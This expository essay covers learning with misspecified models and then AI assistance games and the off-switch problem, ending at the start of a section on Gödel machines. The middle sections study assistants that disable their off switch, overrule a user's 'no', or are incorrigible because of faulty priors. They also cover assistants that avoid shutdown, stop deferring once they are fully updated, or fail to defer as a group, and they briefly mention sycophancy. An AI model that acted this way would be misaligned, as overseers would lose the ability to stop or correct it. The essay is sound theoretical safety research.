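The manager adjusts one number to match her latest output, so her prediction is correct when she repeats a choice, even if her model has the wrong form. Her mistake affects only her predictions about other choices. She thinks moving from 4 to 5 would lower output to 15, so she never moves, and staying at 4 gives her no reason to change her mind.

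Trying 5 once by accident would not change her choice for long. She would produce 17, raise her estimate of b to 8.4 and choose 4.2 next. A period later she would choose about 4.05.

A larger theft can leave her with no resting point. With b = 10, this happens when c is below −12.5. If c is −13 and she starts with 6 units of labour, she keeps cutting production, and by the sixteenth period her formula gives a negative amount of labour. Using five units of labour would have produced an output of 12.

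### How surprise changes what she values

Cohen and Axelrod let the manager value production labour for its own sake. Her utility becomes y + wx, where w starts at zero, and she now chooses half of the sum of w and her estimate of b. Let D be her surprise, the difference between the utility she gets and the utility she expected. After each period t, she changes w as follows:

new w = old w + [(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/|xₜ|] × [Dₜ/xₜ].

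If she cut production and did worse than expected, both factors are negative, so w rises and she comes to like production more. If she increased production and did worse than expected, w falls.

Suppose she starts by producing 6. She gets 16, estimates b at 8.67 and cuts production to 4.33. She expects 18.78 there but gets 16.56, a surprise of −2.22. Since she cut production by 1.67, w rises by (−1.67/4.33) × (−2.22/4.33), or about 0.20. The table compares her with a manager whose w stays at zero.

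| Period | Labour, fixed utility | Output | Labour, changing utility | Output | w after the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 16.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 16.56 | 4.33 | 16.56 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 16.15 | 4.18 | 16.32 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 16.04 | 4.14 | 16.26 | 0.200 |
| Resting point | 4.00 | 16.00 | 4.13 | 16.25 | 0.200 |

The manager's new taste recovers about a quarter of the lost output. She would need a w of 1.6 to make the best choice, but after the second period her surprises are too small to change w much.

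### When the rule helps and when it fails

Cohen and Axelrod found that the rule raised output for many combinations of starting point and loss. With b = 10 and c = −8, it raises output from any start between 1 and about 17.6 except 4, where the manager is never surprised. Starting further from 4 can help because it surprises her more. If she starts at 10, she ends at about 4.70 and produces 16.91. If she starts above 17.6, w grows so large that she assigns more than 6 units and produces less than 16. The formulas break down for starts below 1, with or without the rule. In the factory with c = −13, a start of 6 now leads to a resting point of about 3.41 and an output of about 9.5, instead of collapse.

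The rule can also correct for errors other than a fixed loss. Let h(x) be the estimate of b that the manager forms after choosing x. By the definition of her estimate, true output is −x² + h(x)x, and its slope is −2x + h(x) + xh′(x). The first two terms cancel at her resting point, so there she should increase production if h rises with x and reduce it if h falls as x rises. The surprise divided by x equals the change in her estimate since the previous period. The rule therefore raises w when her estimate and production have moved in the same direction, and lowers it when they have moved in opposite ones. Either change moves her towards higher true output, at least when she is near her resting point.

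Three other errors illustrate this:

- If the thief takes a fixed amount per unit of production labour, the loss only lowers b. Her model is still correct, so she needs no help from the rule.
- If the factory has an unnoticed gain instead of a loss, she assigns too much labour to production. The rule lowers w, as it should.
- If true output is −2x² + 12x, she is wrong about how quickly extra labour stops paying. With a fixed utility she settles at 4 and produces 16, although 3 units would produce 18. With the rule, a start of 5 takes her to about 3.76 and an output of 16.83.

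However, the rule controls the direction of the change but not its size. In the last factory, when she starts at 1, w swings so widely that by the fourth period she wants a negative amount of labour. With a fixed utility, she would have settled at 4.

Random variation causes a different failure, even when her model is exactly right. Suppose b is usually 10 and she is at the best choice of 5. If b rises to 11 for one period, she chooses 5.5. When b returns to 10, she is disappointed after increasing production, and w falls by 0.09. If b instead drops to 9 for one period, she cuts production to 4.5. When b returns to 10, she is pleasantly surprised after cutting production, and w falls by 0.11. Good and bad luck both make her like production less, so over time she drifts away from the best choice. She could reduce the problem by averaging over many periods before changing w, but Cohen and Axelrod's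 simple rule changes w after every surprise.

### A new utility or a useful habit?

Cohen and Axelrod took Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s as their model. Since the program could not search every game to its end, it scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely each side could move. It compared a position's score with the score it got by searching several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to reduce the difference. Samuel did not let the program adjust the weight on having more pieces than the opponent, so that it would keep playing to win.

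The program was still playing to win after these weights changed, and they were a means of winning. One can also call them its utility function and say that its utility changed. The manager's w can be read either way. It may be a correction that helps her produce more, or she may really have come to enjoy production, as someone who takes up running for her health may come to love running.

The two readings imply different choices if she learns about the theft. If w was only a correction, she will drop it and choose 5. If she really values production labour, she will keep w and choose half of 10 + w. Keeping w makes little difference after a start of 6, because she chooses 5.1 and produces 16.99. After a start of 10, however, w is about 1.10, so she chooses 5.55 and produces 16.70, which is less than the 16.91 she was producing before she knew about the theft. Her output falls because the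 new taste had been offsetting her false belief, and only the belief has been corrected.

Cohen and Axelrod also measure their manager's improvement by output, which favours reading w as a correction. If they measured it by her own changing utility, she could gain simply by coming to enjoy labour she was already assigning. Unlike Cyert and DeGroot's consumer, she is not learning a fixed utility, because nothing she observes is evidence about what she enjoys. But people may not be able to adopt and drop tastes at will, and a real change of taste could still be useful to someone who will never discover the theft.

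If the manager trusted her model completely, she would not adopt the rule, because the model implies that, at the resting point of 4, any nonzero w will lower output. She has reason to adopt the rule in advance only if she suspects that her model is wrong, and in that case she could also run an experiment.

### Trying something else on purpose

The manager at 4 could try 5 for one period and see output rise from 16 to 17. If she then tried 6, output would fall back to 16, and she could return to 5. She would have found the best whole number without any model, and output would never have fallen below the 16 she started with.

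Even her existing records would be enough to work out both b and the size of the theft after two periods, if she allowed for a constant loss or gain, c. Her model implies that y + x² should equal bx, so she would change the right-hand side to bx + c. The left-hand side was 52 at x = 6 and 35.33 at x = 4.33. Dividing the difference by the change in x gives b = 10, and then c = 52 − 60 = −8.

In this factory, keeping records and experimenting are clearly better than the surprise rule. But the rule requires no memory beyond the previous period and no idea of what might be missing. These advantages could matter in a factory with hundreds of interacting decisions, where trying every combination would take too long.

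Experimenting also requires her to try options that her model tells her to avoid. Some learning programs use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one of its candidate models at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each is, and acts as if that model were true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a case in which such an agent has two actions and two candidate models, both wrong. As it becomes confident in one model, it stops trying the other action. Despite the random draws, it can get stuck on either action permanently. The draws affect which one, and the paper derives the probability of each.

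### Equilibrium with a wrong model

Economists have since developed a general theory of resting points like the manager's. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium by two conditions. The agent's choice must be optimal given her belief, and her belief must be the best fit among those she considers possible. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for true probabilities q and a model's probabilities q_θ is

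KL = E[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))],

where the average is over the outcomes Y that really occur. It is zero when the model matches the truth and grows as the match gets worse. The agent's own choices determine which outcomes she sees, so changing her choice can change which wrong belief fits best.

If we add bell-shaped noise to the factory's output, the manager's resting point meets both conditions. When she chooses x, her best-fitting estimate of b is still b + c/x, so choosing 4 units of labour leads her to an estimate of 8, which makes 4 units look best to her. The noise also makes it harder to notice that different choices lead to different estimates. Even if she keeps all her records, she can settle at 4 as long as she never considers a model with a constant loss.

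A belief can also settle on a model that clearly doesn't fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give the example of someone who tosses a fair coin but considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With enough tosses, she becomes almost certain that the chance is 0.6, because that has the lowest divergence from 0.5. If she considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, her belief swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

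*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which every model the agent still considers possible must correctly predict the pattern of outcomes she sees from her choices. The coin tosser fails this test because her model predicts 60 percent heads and she sees 50. The manager passes it, which makes her mistake especially hard to detect. Esponda and Pouzo explain that someone with a correct model can also be stuck in this way if she has false beliefs about choices she never makes. But that person has considered the truth, so suitable evidence could lead her to it, whereas no value of b would make the manager's model true.

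*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the same analysis to sycophancy in AI systems, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In its analysis, a system that learns with a wrong model of its environment may settle on either sycophancy or honesty, or keep switching between them. With a correct model and the same rewards, exactly one of the two is stable unless they are tied. This is a theoretical result about a simplified choice between two actions, so it shows how a wrong model could sustain sycophancy but not how often one does.

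Most of this theory takes the wrong model as given. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies when people with such models would survive competition with others, judged by their actual payoffs. Esponda and Pouzo list this as one of two open questions. The other is how someone should choose if she knows that her model is only an approximation. Cohen and Axelrod's rule was an early proposal for this second problem, although their manager does not need to know that her model is only an approximation.

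### When the model breaks

Sometimes a wrong model leads to surprises that no adjustment to the model can explain. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent who has beliefs about what causes what, and fallback beliefs in case something she had ruled out happens. One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the money, many escape, and his utility is −5. His model cannot explain the increase in snakes, so he turns to his fallback beliefs and withdraws the bounty.

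In another example, an invented tribe performs a ritual every morning because its members believe that the sun will not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 if they perform it and 0 if they do not. The sun rises every day, as they predicted. They would learn the truth by skipping the ritual once, but they see no value in skipping it because they are certain of their model. The factory manager is in the same position at 4 units of labour. The governor was luckier, because the choice that looked best to him also exposed his mistake.

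Halpern and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a steady state if nothing is random and she considers the true model possible, though some of her beliefs may still be false. If there is randomness and she does not consider the true model possible, she may never settle. Suppose two levers each pay off half the time. The agent thinks that one pays off three quarters of the time and the other half the time, but does not know which is which. Once she has used either lever for long enough, she concludes that the other is better, so she keeps switching forever. She loses nothing by switching, since the levers are equally good, but she would if it took any time or money.

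### Learning that theft is possible

Suppose somebody tells the manager that thieves might be taking her output. She had never considered this, so she had given it no probability, and ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability from zero. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that she make room for the new possibility by lowering all her old probabilities while keeping their ratios the same.

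For example, suppose she had thought the cause of low output was worn machines with probability 0.6 and poor materials with probability 0.4. If she now gives theft a probability of 0.5, the other two fall to 0.3 and 0.2. If she gives theft 0.25, they fall to 0.45 and 0.3. In both cases, worn machines remain one and a half times as likely as poor materials to be the cause.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. The manager's preferences must satisfy expected utility theory both before and after the discovery. The discovery must not change how she ranks lotteries over the old consequences, or how she ranks acts that differ only in the possibilities she already knew about. They define a state as a full list of what each available act would lead to, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3²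 = 9, while discovering a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, giving 2³ = 8.

She might also discover a new link between an act and a consequence she already knew about. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, but the doctors did not know that mosquitoes spread the disease.

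The rule does not determine how likely the new possibility is, which is the number the manager most needs. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's starting probabilities either. The rule also does not determine what her old records mean if theft is occurring, so she must work that out herself. Her estimate of 8 for b is reasonable only if there is no theft, and she must reinterpret the same records to reach 10. If she catches a thief, she must also rule out some possibilities she previously believed in. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to such discoveries.

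The person who tells her about the theft may have an ulterior motive, such as getting a rival dismissed. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the worry that reverse Bayesianism ignores such motives, and applies the rule only to possibilities that the listener cannot rule out after the disclosure. The manager could also pay people for useful warnings. In the contract auction in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), a bidder who is first, without a tie, to reveal everything that the participants are collectively aware of may receive compensation, even if someone else wins the contract.

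*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) considers an agent that reaches states it had never represented, without anyone telling it about them. The method gives each new state a starting value intended to carry no information, and learns from there. The method's proven limit on losses is competitive with the limits for methods that never face unknown states, although the analysis covers only finite sets of states and actions.

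Before anyone mentions theft, the manager might still suspect that her model is missing something. Halpern and colleagues represent this suspicion with a probability ξ for each action, which is her estimate of the chance that it will reveal something she cannot now foresee, and a single number v*, her guess at the total value of such a discovery, whichever action leads to it. The value of an action becomes

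ξv* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value if nothing unforeseen happens).

Suppose she has settled at 4 and multiplies the value of each later period by a discount factor of 0.9. Producing 16 for ever is worth 16/(1 − 0.9) = 160 to her. Her model predicts that trying 5 once and then returning to 4 would be worth 15 + 0.9 × 160 = 159. If she thinks that trying 5 has a 10 percent chance of revealing something unforeseen, and that staying at 4 has none, she should try it when 0.1v* + 0.9 × 159 is more than 160, which requires v* to be above 169. Producing 17 for ever is worth 170, so a correct guess of v* would just justify the experiment. But she has no obvious way to reach that guess, because she cannot yet describe the discovery she is trying to value.

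## An assistant that is unsure what its user wants

An assistant that does not know what its user wants can ask, whereas the factory manager had to guess the value of a discovery she could not yet describe. Computer scientists study this situation with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility function but only the person knows what it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind these games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and the person's behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

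A machine with a fixed goal can usually achieve more of that goal by staying on, which gives it a reason to stop its user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that a machine that is unsure of its user's utility can have a reason to let her switch it off.

### Booking a hotel

In their game, the assistant considers a single action, which would give the user a utility of U. It has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the assistant off. The assistant's payoff is always the same as hers.

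Neth explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks her utility from the hotel could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The table also includes a more confident assistant, also from Neth, and a more pessimistic one.

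| Range of Alice's possible utility | Book at once | Do nothing | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The confident assistant is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Asking helps only in the other 10 percent of cases, where it prevents an average loss of 5, so the expected gain is just 0.5.

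The general result follows from the value of information. If Alice approves exactly when U is at least 0, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0). Compare that with the alternatives:

gain over acting at once = E[max(−U, 0)]

gain over doing nothing = E[max(U, 0)]

The first quantity is the average loss that her rejections prevent, and the second is the average benefit that her approvals allow, so neither can be negative. The gain from deferring is the smaller of the two, and it is above zero whenever the assistant thinks the action might either help or harm her, however confident it is. This is a case of Good's theorem, since her answer is free information about whether U is positive.

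The result depends on the connection between Alice's answer and her utility. If a coin toss decided whether the first assistant was allowed to book, waiting would be worth only 5, and the assistant would do better to book at once. An assistant that treated its off switch as a random hazard, like a power cut, would therefore have a reason to disable it. The assistant can also gain by asking when it is unsure about something other than Alice's tastes, such as when it knows them exactly but does not know that she has cancelled her trip.

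### A user who makes mistakes

Alice may sometimes approve a hotel she will hate or reject one she would have loved. A common way to model such mistakes makes her probability of approving

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β is a positive number that measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she approves a hotel worth 10 to her about 73 percent of the time and one worth 40 about 98 percent of the time. As β approaches 0 she stops making mistakes, and as it grows her answers become more like coin tosses.

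Suppose the assistant's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that deferring is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where |μ| is the size of μ regardless of its sign. With σ = 30 and β = 10, the limit is 45, so an assistant that expects the hotel to be worth 40 will ask. If it learns more about Alice and σ falls to 20, the limit falls to 20, and it will book without asking. It will also book without asking if σ stays at 30 but β rises to 20, because the limit is then 22.5.

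To derive the limit, suppose μ is positive, so that booking is better than doing nothing, and compare two possible utilities, x and −x. Alice gains x by rejecting a hotel worth −x and loses x by rejecting one worth x. The assistant believes the good hotel is e^(2μx/σ²) times as likely as the bad one, but Alice is e^(x/β) times as likely to reject the bad one as the good one. Asking is better than booking for this pair if the second ratio is larger, which means x/β > 2μx/σ². The x cancels, leaving μ < σ²/(2β), so the answer is the same for every pair. When μ is negative, the same argument compares asking with doing nothing.

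A designer could make the assistant ask more often by giving it a larger σ than the evidence warrants, but it would then accept too many of Alice's mistaken rejections and serve her less well. The normal belief and the formula for her mistakes are convenient but unrealistic assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the assistant's choice depends on only five statistics.

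The assistant must also represent its own uncertainty about the user's utility. In Benavoli and colleagues' version of the game, it first learns about the user from her past choices, such as which of two risottos with different amounts of butter she preferred. They prove that if she makes random mistakes, an assistant with no uncertainty about her utility never does best by deferring. In their simulation of 1,000 cases, each with 30 error-prone choices, an assistant that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, while assistants that kept a probability distribution sometimes did.

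Asking a question can itself lower Alice's utility. If each question lowers it by 1 unit, asking is worth 17 in the first row of the hotel table, which is still better than booking. In the second row, asking is worth 39.5, and the assistant should book. If asking lowers her utility at all, an assistant that is certain of her utility has no reason to ask, even if she never makes mistakes.

### Listening without obeying

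An assistant that refuses free information, as the maxmin bettor did with the coin, might book without asking. Neth has another argument, which applies even to an assistant that values information. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether she likes the hotel or not. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself about what she wants. For the confident assistant, asking is now worth

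0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is below 40 once ε is above about 1.2 percent, so even a very small chance of a misleading answer makes the assistant book without asking. For the less confident assistant in the first row, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε reaches about 31 percent, so it still asks when a misleading answer is much more likely.

An assistant that values information may still decline to ask, because deferring commits it to obeying the answer, and Good's theorem covers only an agent that stays free to choose after learning. Suppose ε is 2 percent and the confident assistant may listen and then do as it likes. If it seems to hear "no", it still thinks there is about a 16 percent chance that Alice would like the hotel. The expected utility of booking is then about 2.8, so it books anyway. Listening does it no harm because it doesn't have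 to obey. In the original game, it never matters whether the assistant must obey, because a perfectly reliable "no" makes it want to stop anyway.

Neth accepts that an assistant with good evidence should sometimes overrule a doubtful answer, if its prior (its starting probabilities for her utility) is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify a person's utility correctly, and now they have to specify the prior correctly, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes could also be much higher than a hotel booking. In another example from Russell, a machine confident in its plan to stop climate change might go ahead without asking and permanently turn the sky orange.

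Neth sees no good reason to think that such failures would be rare. The limits of 1.2 and 31 percent suggest that their frequency depends heavily on how confident the assistant is, and the model doesn't show how confident real assistants would be. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a user gains nothing by lying to an assistant that shares her utility function, as it does in an assistance game, at least if her choices contain no random errors. Her misleading answers would then come from mishearing or self-deception.

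### When the assistant knows something the user does not

In the original game, Alice has all the information she needs to judge the proposal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when the assistant has seen something that she has not. In the paper's main example, a user who wants to delete some files knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

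| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Always asking is worth 1 on average over both versions.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running the legacy code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. Overall, this plan is worth 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user and an assistant that wants only what she wants, always deferring may not be best.

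In this example, if the assistant could tell the user which type of code it had written, she could make every decision herself and get an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the user already knows everything the assistant knows, or if it can tell her all of it.

Smaller improvements in what the user knows can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system has three equally likely versions and the code has two equally likely types.

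| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is worth 1: the assistant asks about both types of code, and she approves only on version 2.0. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which she refuses only on version 1.0. This plan is worth 4/3, while always asking would now be worth 7/6. The extra information makes her better off, but she has fewer chances to stop the assistant.

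By the measure in the table, she should welcome the change. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs in such a model may leave out part of what she wants. In that case, a gain of 1/6 might not be worth giving up the chance to refuse code A.

### Options the user cannot rank

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually make people choose even when they find neither answer better. The student with offers from a law firm and an orchestra might choose law on Monday and music on Tuesday if forced to choose each time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that such a person will look irrational to the assistant. If the assistant treats her reversals as mistakes, it will overestimate β and may stop deferring to her when it should.

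Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by letting the user have several utility functions, as the student did. One choice dominates another if at least one function favours it and none favours the other. They prove that if the user makes no mistakes, neither acting at once nor doing nothing dominates deferring. If she makes random mistakes and the assistant is certain, another choice always dominates deferring. If she makes mistakes and the assistant is uncertain, whether another choice dominates deferring depends on the case.

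These results resemble those for a single utility function, but the guarantee is weaker. Suppose a hotel scores 30 on Alice's utility function for comfort and −10 on the one for thrift. Doing nothing scores 0 on both, so neither choice dominates the other. An assistant that compares options only by dominance may be permitted, but not required, to defer. Benavoli and colleagues expect an assistant to defer more often when it must estimate several utility functions, because it will be less certain of them, but they have not proved this.

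### Two assistants with one manager

Assistants that would each defer when working alone may not defer when they work together. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a marketing manager with two assistants, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each assistant can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask the manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the total utility is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would be worth if it ran alone.

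Each assistant expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is also 1, so the limit σ²/(2β) is 0.5. If the other had scrapped its campaign, each assistant would ask, because 0.48 is below the limit. The table gives the expected utility of each combination under the first assistant's beliefs, then under the second's.

| | Second launches | Second asks | Second scraps |
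|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The cell where both assistants launch is the only one in which neither would gain by changing its own choice. If the first assistant asks, the manager might decide to run only the second campaign, which the first assistant expects to lose money. Launching rules that out, and the second assistant reasons the same way.

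The single-assistant limit also explains this result when applied to what a launch adds. When the second campaign is running, launching the first adds 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). Under the first assistant's beliefs, this amount has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The mean is well above the limit, so the assistant launches without asking.

If the total utility were u₁ + u₂, a launch would add the same amount whatever the other assistant did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in that case, assistants that defer individually also defer as a group. But this can fail if the total differs even slightly from a sum. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. If it were alone, an assistant that expects 0.4 from its own campaign would ask the user. When the other campaign is running, however, it expects a launch to add 0.55, which is above 0.5.

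The assistants in this model choose simultaneously and cannot talk to each other. Each knows the other disagrees about both campaigns, but neither revises its beliefs. Real assistants might share their evidence and come to agree, so the example shows that group deference can fail, but not how often it would.

### When the truth is missing from the model

The factory manager could not learn about the theft because no value of b allowed for it. An assistant's model of its user can have the same defect. Suppose the assistant is certain that Alice's utility from the hotel is between 5 and 90, but the true figure is −20. It expects her to approve, so it sees no gain in asking, and it will book without asking if asking has even a slight downside or there is any chance she would answer wrongly. If she did say "no", it would have to conclude that she had made a mistake.

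*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a programming error has this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An assistant can follow a safe plan, worth 1, or a risky plan, worth 2 to one kind of user and −50 to another. The two kinds of user are equally likely. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the assistant believe the risky plan is worth 54 to the second kind.

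A faulty assistant chooses the risky plan whatever the user tells it. It may be able to tell from her orders which kind of user she is, but it judges the plan best for both kinds. There is a 5 percent chance that the assistant is faulty and the user is the kind who gets −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the user does worse on average than if she had never used the assistant. An off switch does not help if the assistant decides whether to obey it.

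Suppose instead that the programmers hard-code the assistant to obey a shutdown order. The user can then order the safe plan and shut the assistant down if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty assistant has a reason to avoid the point at which she could stop it, if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down would make working assistants shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on would make it indifferent between the two, so a small benefit from avoiding the switch would be enough to make it avoid the switch.

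Carey also examines a proposal by Milli and colleagues to test the assistant's model before trusting it. The assistant follows orders for a trial period, and if its model has predicted those orders badly, it defers from then on. This fails if the assistant cannot tell two actions apart. Suppose its model treats shutting down and carrying on as the same action, and the assistant always carries on when it tries to perform that action. It would predict every shutdown order correctly and pass the test, even though it could not obey them.

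This does not contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the assistant's beliefs about the user are correct. *Human Control* (2023) sets out further conditions and proves that an assistant of this kind shuts down when it should if they hold. For example, the assistant must be able to shut itself down and must know what the user has observed, and the user must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better. These conditions are demanding, especially for an off switch meant to work after something has gone wrong.

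### When nothing is left to learn

Even with a correct prior, an assistant has less reason to defer as it learns more about what its user wants. Once it is certain that the hotel is worth 35 to Alice, asking her and booking it are both worth 35, or asking is worth less if she sometimes makes mistakes. In the normal model, the limit σ²/(2β) falls to zero as σ does.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine might let people switch it off because they know something about its true goal that it does not. But it might do even better by observing them until it had learned the goal, and then it would have no further reason to defer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the off-switch game's inventors themselves raised the possibility that a machine may not need the off switch to learn. If it can get the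 same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. For example, if Alice's old hotel reviews would show whether she would like the hotel, reading them is worth 18 to the first assistant, the same as asking her.

If the assistant has learned correctly, this seems harmless, since it will book only hotels that Alice would have approved. It would still have a reason to ask whenever she might know a relevant fact that it did not. Benavoli and colleagues add that her choices can never fully reveal her utility function, because many functions fit the same choices. But this remaining uncertainty may not give the assistant a reason to ask, since it has one only if it is unsure whether she would approve.

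The objection is much stronger when the assistant becomes certain of something false or has the wrong goal to begin with. An assistant's uncertainty protects its user only if it concerns the right question. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between the institute and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is not sure what that colour is. The machine has a reason to ask people about colours, but no reason to ask whether they want paperclips. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* makes the related point that even a permanently misaligned machine would try to learn what people want, because the knowledge would be useful to it.

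### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that still works when the rest of the system is wrong. It would be a small module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that detects shutdown orders and overrides everything else. The assistant would also need to have a small incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. Carey does not provide such a system but thinks one could be described within the assistance-game framework.

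Another approach gives obedience strict priority over usefulness. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate utilities in a fixed order, so that the machine considers its task only after satisfying the safety requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly puts a shutdown instruction above every other task. Alice's order to stop would then outweigh booking any hotel, however sure the assistant was that she would love it.

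Such an assistant violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, because no improvement in its task can make up for even a tiny increase in the chance of disobedience. Following the rule literally could make the assistant useless, since almost any action might slightly change that chance. A designer could have it ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept. The assistant would still have to recognise a shutdown order and know which actions would obey it, so Carey's example of an assistant that confuses shutting down with carrying on would remain a problem.

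## A program that must prove a change is an improvement

Alice's assistant could ask her before it acted, but a program that rewrites its own code could instead require a proof that the change is an improvement. A valid proof from true premises never supports a bad change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design based on this idea and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

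### How the machine works

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. Its premises, or axioms, cover the following:

- how each instruction changes the state of the computer
- what computations and physical actions cost, and which inputs count as rewards
- how the environment may respond to what the machine does
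- arithmetic and probability
- the machine's own starting code
- the utility function, which is typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

A program can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own code.

The search then repeats three steps:

1. Run a short program that writes a candidate rewrite and builds a proof about it. This program can add only axioms, valid inferences and readings of the machine's own memory, so it cannot insert an invalid step.
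2. Check whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher utility than carrying on unchanged.
3. If it does, and that time has not yet passed, switch. Otherwise keep searching.

Each proof-writing program has a starting probability P and runs for 2ⁱ × P steps in round i. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps in round 10. If a program needs f steps to produce the right proof, the search takes at most a small multiple of f/P steps. That can still be a very long time, since a program of 20 instructions, with ten possibilities for each, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But the machine can replace the search itself with a faster one if it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

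A proof only has to establish which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may easily prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. It can change that part of its plan and work out the route later.

### What the optimality theorem covers

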